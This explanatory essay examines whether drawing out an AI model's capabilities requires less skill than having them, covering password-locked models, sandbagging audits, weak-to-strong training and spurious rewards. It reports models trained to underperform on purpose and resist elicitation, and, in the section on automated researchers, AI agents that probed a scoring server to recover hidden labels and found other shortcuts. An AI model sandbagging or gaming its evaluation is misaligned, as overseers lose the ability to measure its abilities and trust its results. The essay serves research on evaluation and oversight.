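# Whether eliciting a capability is easier than having it

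## The argument that a weaker elicitor is enough

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show what it can do. Developers and outside evaluators do it before deciding how to release a model, because a model can have dangerous abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. One such ability is writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in someone else's software to take control of it.

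An evaluator who could not write a working exploit herself can still find out whether a model can. She names a target, asks for an attack, leaves the model running overnight and tries the result in the morning. Something close to this happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws permitting remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on another machine over a network, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

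The model in this story is the *subject model*, the one under test. The engineer is the *elicitor*, meaning the person, model or agent trying to get the subject model to show what it can do. *Elicitation* is anything the elicitor tries, such as rewording the prompt, supplying tools, drawing many attempts or training the model further. The engineers were presumably much worse at the task than the model, but that didn't matter. Whether this generalises is important because the models that most need testing often outperform their testers.

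### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable, informal account of what a model can do. A model *exhibits* a capability when it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability when it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively hand the capability over. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. If a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is *hidden* from her.

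A model can have a capability and fail to show it for a trivial reason. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This is a particular problem for weak elicitors, who may get worse answers than the model can give because they write like beginners.

They can also come apart on purpose. *Sandbagging*, a word from competitive sport, is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test.

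When prompting isn't enough, evaluators turn to training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often *demonstrations* (worked examples of good performance). In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The definition of possession covers only prompts, so it leaves out abilities that a little training would reveal but no prompt would. When training improves a model's performance, it is therefore unclear whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the training.

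### The argument, and three things "easier" can mean

The case for the weaker elicitor runs as follows.

1. The subject model can produce good outputs on the task, at least some of the time.
2. The elicitor can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Selecting outputs on the elicitor's judgement, or training the model on that judgement, brings the ability out.
4. So the elicitor doesn't need to have the ability.

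People who sum this up as "eliciting a capability is easier than having it" may have any of three claims in mind.

The claim may mean that the elicitor can be less skilled at the task than the subject model. This is the conclusion of the numbered argument, and the overnight exploit is an example.

It may be about cost: drawing an ability out takes less data and computing than training it in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that a latent ability may need very little of either, which could put it within reach of people with few resources, while an ability that a model has to be taught sits behind a higher and more predictable barrier. The trouble is telling which case one is in. A latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and accuracy can rise with more data in both. Their proposed measure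 counts information instead. Take the model's surprise at the correct answer to each of n training examples, just before it learns from that example, and add these up; then subtract n times the trained model's average surprise on fresh examples:

excess description length = (total surprise during first exposure) − n × (average surprise after training)

The remainder, in bits, is the predictive structure that training moved from the examples into the model. The paper develops this through theorems and toy models, so it does more to show how to test the claim that elicitation takes little computing than to settle it. Elicitation that takes little computing may also still require skill. If only an expert can write the handful of demonstrations it uses, the elicitor needs an expert.

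Finally, the claim may be that if a competent elicitor tries and fails, the model probably lacks the ability. Developers rely on this whenever they argue that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous task. This is by far the most demanding of the three claims, and the argument from premises does not support it. If the engineers at Anthropic had woken to find no exploit, that would have been evidence that the model couldn't write one only to the extent that their request would have worked on a model that could. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly argue from their definition that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a hard-to-find prompt might always exist.

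### Is judging easier than making?

The argument gets its plausibility from the second premise, which rests on the *generation–verification gap*, the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct output and how hard it is to recognize one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many trials but checking a filled-in grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

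The asymmetry comes from search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can already produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, though the search may take longer than the universe will last. The subject model proposes far better candidates than blind guessing would, so an elicitor who could in principle have found the answer alone gets it in a night. The paper also cautions that when the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, selecting with it raises the expected quality of the output but guarantees nothing about any particular output.

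Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the idea into a number. Write J(f) for the average quality of what a generator f produces. Let a verifier g score the outputs, and give the better-scoring ones more weight. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In their illustration, a model answers a question about babysitting pay five times and gets it right three times, or 60%. The verifier passes three answers, two of them right. Accuracy among those three is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Selection helped even though the verifier misjudged two of the five answers, rejecting a correct one and passing a wrong one. The formula measures how much checking improves accuracy, which isn't quite the same as how much easier checking is than answering.

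Their conditions for a model to improve by this route closely match the premises. The model's outputs have to vary in quality, verification has to be informative, and training has to reproduce what the selection favoured. If training loses at most ε in average quality, the trained model beats the old one by at least gap(f, g) − ε.

The gap can also be negative. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic, Song and colleagues had models of different sizes select among each other's answers. With one method of verification, a Qwen-2 model of 72 billion parameters raised the accuracy of answers from a half-billion-parameter model in the same family by about 25 points. When the small model selected among the large one's answers, accuracy fell by about 4 points. The large model's answers left less room for improvement, which explains some of the contrast but not the fall. The small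 model was picking worse than chance, and an elicitor in that position would do better to leave the subject model's answers alone.

By contrast, in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to open-ended mathematics problems step by step, three models checked their own solutions, and each judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper concludes that a verifier may not have to be as powerful as the strongest generators to catch their errors. Exceeding the share of correctly written steps is a low bar, though, because a checker that approved every step without reading would agree with the human annotators exactly as often as the steps were right. Beating that rate shows some discernment, but these models were judging work at their own level, so the result doesn't test whether a weaker model could judge a stronger one's work.

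In 2022, two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, debated on an online forum whether judging work is generally easier than producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that people could not check advanced AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano disagreed, arguing that in practical research and development, checking is much easier than producing almost everywhere. When a reader asked for examples, he replied that it's easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and that even a mediocre member of the field can spot an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also cited physical theories, computer chips and software, provided the judge can run the software, ask for explanations and demand good tests.

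Wentworth answered that expertise in most fields is no easier to verify than to generate, because most of the difficulty lies in working out what questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which takes expertise. Another participant offered hacking as a test case, arguing that a person with no skill at it should still be able to see whether a particular hack works. Wentworth replied that a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later.

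That view is right about hiring programmers, but it mostly doesn't apply to the evaluator with the exploit, because an attack can succeed even if nobody can maintain it. Crude success is often what matters in tests for dangerous capabilities, which is convenient for evaluators.

Later that year Wentworth pressed the point with an example from computability theory. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether any given program halts. He argued that people think checking is easier because they have in mind problems where it is, such as Sudoku and factoring. Christiano answered, roughly, that he would send a baffling program back and ask for one that obviously halts. Wentworth thought this would fail against an adversary, who would look for outputs that fool the checker without seeming baffling. Christiano replied that although it's extremely hard to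 tell whether code has a security flaw, it's quite easy to confirm a *correct claim* that it has one.

That last distinction is the useful one for elicitation. One working example proves that a model can write an exploit, just as it proves that a flaw exists, but showing that a model can't write one is like showing that code is secure, which no single example can do. Sending work back is sensible for someone who wants a job done, but it can make a measurement less accurate. If an evaluator rejects a good output because she can't follow it, she records a success as a failure.

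Two years later, Wentworth restated the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that a random household object, if researched deeply, will usually turn out to be bad in ways the buyer never thought to look for. Commenters objected that he had changed the claim. Christiano's side holds that evaluating a thing of a given complexity is easier than creating one, so a disappointing refrigerator is a counterexample only if building a better one is easier than noticing the flaws. The objection seems fair, but the relative claim doesn't help an elicitor much. If designing the refrigerator takes ten years and evaluating it properly takes one, evaluation is ten times easier but still out of reach for someone with an afternoon. The second premise requires checking to be easy *enough* for the elicitor at hand, and whether it is will differ from task to task.

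### The elicitor's other jobs

Even if checking is easy enough for a weak elicitor, the elicitor must also set the right task and get the model to attempt it well at least sometimes. The generation–verification gap concerns only checking. The argument assumes the elicitor can do the other two things, but a weak elicitor can fail at either.

Wentworth's complaint about knowing what to ask is strongest when applied to setting the task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that research on the gap compares producing a solution with checking one *against a given standard*. Someone has to write that standard, and writing it is generation from scratch, closer to recalling an answer than to recognising one. An evaluator who knows little about security may pick a target with no reachable flaw, or define success so narrowly that a clever partial attack counts for nothing. Either mistake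 would make the result misleading, even if her check were perfect.

The overnight exploit makes the work of choosing a task easy to overlook, because in that case it took almost no effort. Remote code execution is a standard category, and an engineer can ask for it by name without knowing how anyone achieves it. Elsewhere in the same work, choosing the task did take expertise. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs, which are errors in how a program reads and writes memory, partly because a standard tool reliably separates real ones from imagined ones and partly because their team had long experience of exploiting them. A lay elicitor who adopts their choice relies heavily on their skill in picking an area where results are easy to check.

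Judgement doesn't directly help with the separate difficulty of getting the model to attempt the task well. Selection can only choose among the outputs the model produces. As Greenblatt and colleagues stress, reinforcement learning has the same dependence, because if the model never happens on a good attempt while exploring, there is nothing for the reward to strengthen. The usual solution is to fine-tune on demonstrations of good attempts. But someone has to produce them, and for a task at which the model surpasses every available person, perhaps nobody can. Relying on demonstrations therefore brings back the requirement that the argument was supposed to remove, that the elicitor have the ability.

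If the model is honest, the elicitor may succeed just by asking many times, since a model that writes a working exploit once in 200 tries will eventually produce one. But a model that is sandbagging, or holding back on purpose, may never produce a good attempt however often the elicitor asks, in which case even a flawless check would have nothing to select.

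## Recovering a hidden ability from models trained to conceal it

To test whether an elicitor can reach an ability that a model is holding back, a researcher needs a model known to have one. Natural examples are scarce, and if the elicitor fails on one, nobody knows whether there was a hidden ability to find. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues created their own examples by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. By comparing the results with the models' performance when given the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method had recovered.

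### How to lock a model

They built each *password-locked model* in four steps. (A *policy* here is just a way of responding to prompts.)

1. Take a capable model and, for most tasks, train it further until it is as good at the task as possible. This gives the strong policy.
2. Take a much weaker model and train it to imitate the strong policy. It can't do this well, but it learns to make a proper attempt. This gives the weak policy.
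3. Collect answers from both. Put the password before and after the problem wherever the answer comes from the strong policy. Where it comes from the weak policy, use no password or a wrong one.
4. Train the original capable model to reproduce the whole collection.

The finished model has the strong ability, because the password brings it out without supplying any skill, but anyone without the password sees only the weak one. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples carried a wrong password. One of these was a warning to read the questions carefully, so the model had to learn to respond to one particular sentence rather than to any call for care.

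Greenblatt and colleagues did this for four tasks, using openly available models that were small even by 2024 standards, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics (the MATH benchmark) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
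| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (the MMLU benchmark) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

### What demonstrations recover

On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full worked answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise. On the critique task, however, performance rose quickly but levelled off well below what the password produced, probably because the strong policy for that task was trained with reinforcement learning and wrote better critiques than the reference ones. The gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came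 from the strong policy itself.

Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored the hidden ability in the others, and training on code helped with mathematics and vice versa. This usually held even when each domain had its own password.

These results support the claim that eliciting an ability can take little effort. They give much less support to the claim that the elicitor can be weak, because the demonstrations came from GPT-4, which was far better at these tasks than the locked seven-billion-parameter model. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalisation*. But it often remained far below its full ability, even with more demonstrations. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in areas such as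 cyberattacks by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later used a model ten times larger and set two teams against each other. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose unless given a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to work out which ones were underperforming on purpose. It classified one of the five correctly.

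Then the blue team gained permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on one transcript at a time, each showing Claude Opus 4 solving a problem that the model had struggled with. Cedar, one of the underperforming models, then did better than it had with its password. The other, Oak, held back only on a set of hacking exercises, which the team ran out of time to train on. When the researchers tried this afterwards, one demonstration was enough to recover Oak's ability too. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because harmless models sometimes improved as well, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been concealing an ability.

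### When the elicitor can only keep score

A weak elicitor may have no good demonstrations to give. In the experiment closest to this situation, the elicitor has only a score for each answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and never has to solve a problem herself.

Greenblatt and colleagues used *expert iteration* as one method for this. In each round, the model attempts 640 problems once each. The elicitor keeps the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties, and fine-tunes the model on them. The updated model then attempts another 640 problems. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 scored answers.

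The result depends heavily on how often the locked model succeeds at the start. Suppose it gets 5% of problems right. A round then yields about 32 correct answers, which make up half of the 64 that the elicitor keeps; the rest are failures picked at random. Training on this half-correct set should raise the success rate well above 5%, so the next round has more successes to choose from. Once the rate passes 10%, the whole training set is correct. Selection can therefore make successes up to ten times as common in the training set as in the model's output. But if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a correct answer turns up about once in 16 rounds, and the other 63 answers kept in that round are wrong. If the model never succeeds, the elicitor is picking at random among failures.

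On code and critiques, expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the weak policy that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model didn't find good solutions. The method failed when the locked model's visible behaviour was random text. The elicitor could tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in all of these cases, so her judgement can't explain the difference. In the cases that went badly, the locked model gave her too few right answers to recognise.

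In a variation on the code task, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with quality ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The model being trained learned slightly faster at first, but its performance later got worse because the highest-rated answers weren't always correct code.

Another variation was more promising for a weak elicitor. The locked model was first fine-tuned on a few mediocre demonstrations from Pythia-7B, then trained with scoring. This often reached high performance in fewer steps than scoring alone. The demonstrations only had to be good enough for the model to start succeeding occasionally. An elicitor who is bad at a task but not hopeless may be able to provide such demonstrations.

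This assumes that the model doesn't resist. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models trained to avoid their best actions can withstand reinforcement learning but recover the hidden ability after fine-tuning on ordinary examples.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Some results in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues leave it unclear whether training supplied an ability or uncovered it, even though unlocking a model with its password should show what it could do beforehand. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. One of the harmless models gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Either these models had abilities that their passwords and ordinary prompts didn't bring out, or they learned something new from a single example.

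After one demonstration of noughts and crosses, most of the models won nearly every game. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Success after a single example is therefore weak evidence that the ability was already there, unless the example's contents are also known.

Eliciting a capability should take few bits relative to the improvement it produces, while teaching one should take many, as measured by the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues proposed.

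Suppose a model could respond to a task in eight ways and gives each the same probability of being right. If each way leads to a different answer to some question, one worked answer identifies the right way. That takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the model already has whatever skill that way requires. A letter from A to D conveys at most two bits on average, while a page of working can convey far more. This fits the finding that multiple choice needed hundreds of demonstrations where longer tasks needed one. A yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit on average, so Donoway and colleagues' claim that it can convey many bits about which rule applies holds only for surprising labels.

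Teaching looks different because the model has to collect many pieces. In their simplified model of it, a task consists of K separate concepts, each training example shows one of them at random, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every later example that uses it. After n examples, the average information absorbed per example is about

(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, this rises from roughly 0.05Δ per example after 10 examples to a peak of roughly 0.30Δ after 179, then falls to roughly 0.10Δ after 1,000. The early examples contribute little because the model still lacks most of the concepts in the test. When training only elicits an ability, the yield per example falls from the start. So an evaluator could in principle train on sets of different sizes and check whether the yield rises before it falls.

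Experiments broadly support this. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and that a few bits in one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also describe a causal test in which teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand changed a later task from teaching to eliciting, and cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

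Adding a small amount of information to a model requires changing few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the model's total.

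In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a model on blatant examples of it while letting only a fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up under this restriction, while a model without it should struggle. They tried this on a version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. For lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never found in the model, the figure was zero.

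The auditor in this test doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is an advantage, but she does need to know which behaviour to look for. Kane and colleagues studied things a model is inclined to do, all of which it was already able to do, so they haven't yet shown that the test can tell a hidden skill from a missing one. They also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

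Excess description length depends on the training procedure, so comparisons have to keep that procedure fixed. Donoway and colleagues worked it out only for training on demonstrations, and there is no equivalent yet for an elicitor who can only score the model's outputs.

### Why a short key can be hard to find

An ability can be only a few bits away and still be hard for an elicitor to find. The password, for example, is an eight-word sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word takes about 13 bits to specify, and the whole sentence about 106. Anyone who is told the password can unlock the model without knowing how to program.

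Someone guessing the password would have 10,000⁸, or 10³², possible sentences to try. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take more than a billion billion years. If the lock responds only to the exact sentence, near misses don't help, since a guess with seven words right gets the same poor answers as a guess with none. The elicitor would recognise the correct password at once, because the model's answers would suddenly improve. But as with factoring the product of two large primes, being able to check an answer easily doesn't give her a practical way to find it.

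The calculation exaggerates the difficulty for these models. The password is an ordinary English sentence, so a sensible search would start with sentences people might write. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompting, and they warn against using the models to judge how well such prompting works. But whatever the exact number, excess description length measures only the information a model absorbs and leaves out the work of finding the right information.

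Fine-tuning recovers the ability without anyone finding the password. A failed guess at the password rules out only one sentence, whereas a demonstration gives the training procedure a target for every word of the answer. The procedure can then calculate how to change the model's parameters to make each word more likely, and the model starts giving good answers without the password.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting hidden abilities from password-locked models. According to Jang and colleagues, methods that involved fine-tuning generally worked better than putting worked examples in the prompt. Hofstätter and colleagues also made some of the locks tougher with a training technique called circuit breaking. Taylor and colleagues report that steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on those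 models, but fine-tuning still worked.

### How real concealment might differ

A password lock is a simple rule, but Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hide an ability for other reasons, and in ways that depend on context far more intricately than on whether one sentence is present. Their locks may also have been fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak policy's own answers slightly improved its performance, though those answers contained nothing worth learning. This suggests that almost any training weakened some of the locks a little.

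The set-up made elicitation easier in two other ways. Most of the locked models had learned to copy a policy specially trained for the task, so the strong behaviour was probably easier to recover than an ability a model had picked up incidentally. And because the weak policy had learned from the strong one, even the locked model's bad answers were attempts of roughly the right kind, with an occasional success for expert iteration to build on. A real model that was holding back might not produce usable attempts like these.

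Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the order of training mattered by comparing very small models on a toy task, some locked after they were trained and others locked from the beginning. Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small.

Taylor and colleagues add that a model that conceals its abilities in pursuit of some goal might adapt to whatever the elicitor tries. It might also be easier to catch, since it may have to reason about when to hold back, and an evaluator could read that reasoning. They trained their own models directly to hold back, so those models didn't need to reason about it.

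Concealment confined to one task poses a more concrete problem. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model in one domain also recovered its abilities in others, but in those experiments the model was holding back in all of them. Similarly, Cedar underperformed across many tasks, and a demonstration on one usually helped with the rest. But training Oak on general reasoning problems improved its reasoning by 7 points without changing its hacking score. For open-ended work such as research, where nobody can supply a good demonstration or reliably score the results, Taylor and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have to train on tasks they can check and hope the effect carries over, which it wouldn't with a model like Oak.

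## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

An evaluator who can't write good demonstrations or score answers reliably can still offer opinions, some of them wrong. *Weak-to-strong training* tests how useful such opinions are for training a strong model. A weak model, standing in for the evaluator, labels a set of examples, for instance by marking solutions right or wrong. The strong model then trains on those labels, mistakes included. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a locked model outperformed the weaker model whose demonstrations it trained on, but labels are easier to provide than demonstrations because the evaluator only has to judge.

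The usual score is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It compares the weak teacher, the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the same strong model trained on true labels, which is the ceiling.

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 90%. If the student reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

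The formula includes the ceiling, so nobody can compute it without true labels. On a task that no one can label, an evaluator could not tell whether they had recovered 20% of the gap or 80%.

### What the first experiments recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023). They fine-tuned small models on true labels to serve as weak teachers, then used them to label new examples for training larger models in the GPT-4 family. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results varied a lot by task.

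| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered by simply training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two answers to a question about, say, ethics or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size |
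| ChatGPT preferences | Which of several replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can outperform its teacher because a strong pretrained model already represents the relevant distinctions, so the labels only have to indicate which one to use. For example, a teacher might correctly label seven of ten examples that look alike to the student. If the student can't find a pattern that separates the three mistakes, its best guess is to give all ten the majority label, which is the right one. But if the teacher always labels longer answers as better, a capable student can learn that pattern and will then reproduce the mistakes.

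Real teachers make mistakes of both sorts. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying some errors. Larger students copied less. To reduce copying further, the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, without any improvement in the labels.

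Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may make the method look better than it is. A future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, and could imitate human mistakes when trained on human labels. The student had also probably read online discussions of things similar to their language tasks. They tested this second concern with image models trained on unlabelled pictures. Training a simple classifier on top of such a model, with labels from an old image classifier called AlexNet, still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap.

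### Nine agents looking for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better training methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

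Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned the PGR for any predictions submitted to it. Within five days, after about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 in computing and model fees, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents had about seven times the 112 hours that two people would put in working eight hours a day for a week, but $22 an hour is cheap for research of this kind.

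The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. A fixed workflow also limited their progress.

One of their methods, which scored 0.93, shows that a weak teacher may need to contribute very little. It first searches the strong model's internal activity for a direction that behaves like a distinction between true and false, using only the requirement that the model's judgements be consistent with one another. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the majority of the weak labels, which takes one bit of information from them. It then trains the strong model briefly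 on the weak labels, giving more weight to examples where those labels agree with the internal signal. Finally, without using any labels, it makes small random changes to the strong model and favours those that make its predictions confident and unaffected by the order in which the two replies appear.

To see whether such ideas work elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to checking mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the method. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics. On code it recovered 0.47, about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

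Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well below the leaders, so the trial is weak evidence about the best methods. Wen and colleagues blame the weak preferences they got from the base model when they made it choose between two replies with a single letter. They suspect that they failed to elicit its judgement properly.

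### The agents had more than weak labels

The elicitor was Claude Opus 4.6, which was far more capable than either Qwen model. It designed the experiments, wrote the code and diagnosed the failures, while the half-billion-parameter teacher only supplied labels.

The agents could also learn the right answers from the server. It computed PGR from the true labels, which the researchers had removed from the workspaces, and the agents could query it without limit. On a task with two possible labels, an agent can change one prediction, resubmit the set and see whether the score rises. If the reported score is precise enough, 1,001 submissions reveal 1,000 labels. The agents found this trick themselves and used it on the five test examples they were least sure of.

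The agents found other shortcuts too. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents wrote their own tests and ran the programs against them. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models tended to be right. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the version with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

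None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. The shortcuts were common enough on mathematics and code that the researchers used those tasks only to test transfer. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

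Disqualifying cheats doesn't remove the advantage, because an agent that honestly tries a hundred methods and keeps the one with the highest PGR has still used true labels to choose it. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels as they went, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. For the agents, the transfer scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because they come from tasks the agents hadn't used to develop their methods.

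An evaluator could still let capable agents develop a training method on tasks with known answers, then apply it to a task that nobody can label. The method would have to transfer to that task, and in these trials the results of transfer ranged from nearly complete recovery to harm. Without labels, she couldn't compute the PGR to find out how well it had worked.

### Rewards that carry no information

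One bit from the teacher may be able to settle a large part of the problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the teacher contributes nothing. They trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

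| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with coin tosses in place of true answers produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that true answers did. On its face, this is strong support for the idea that something with no ability of its own can elicit an ability in a model.

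Spurious rewards didn't help every model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when trained on true answers.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share containing code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, so a single sentence was enough to elicit a good part of the hidden performance. The same sentence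 lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by over 21 points.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to write, because the training algorithm *clips* its updates, limiting how far each can change the probability of a word. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Without clipping, the changes from random rewards should cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word that starts at 50% can reach the upper limit at 60%, after which high rewards stop raising its probability but low ones still lower it. A word that starts at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the limit, which is impossible, so high rewards can always keep raising its probability.

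### Remembered answers

Strengthening what a model already tends to write is useful if the model has seen the answers. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. The obvious explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the model's training data included test problems and their solutions.

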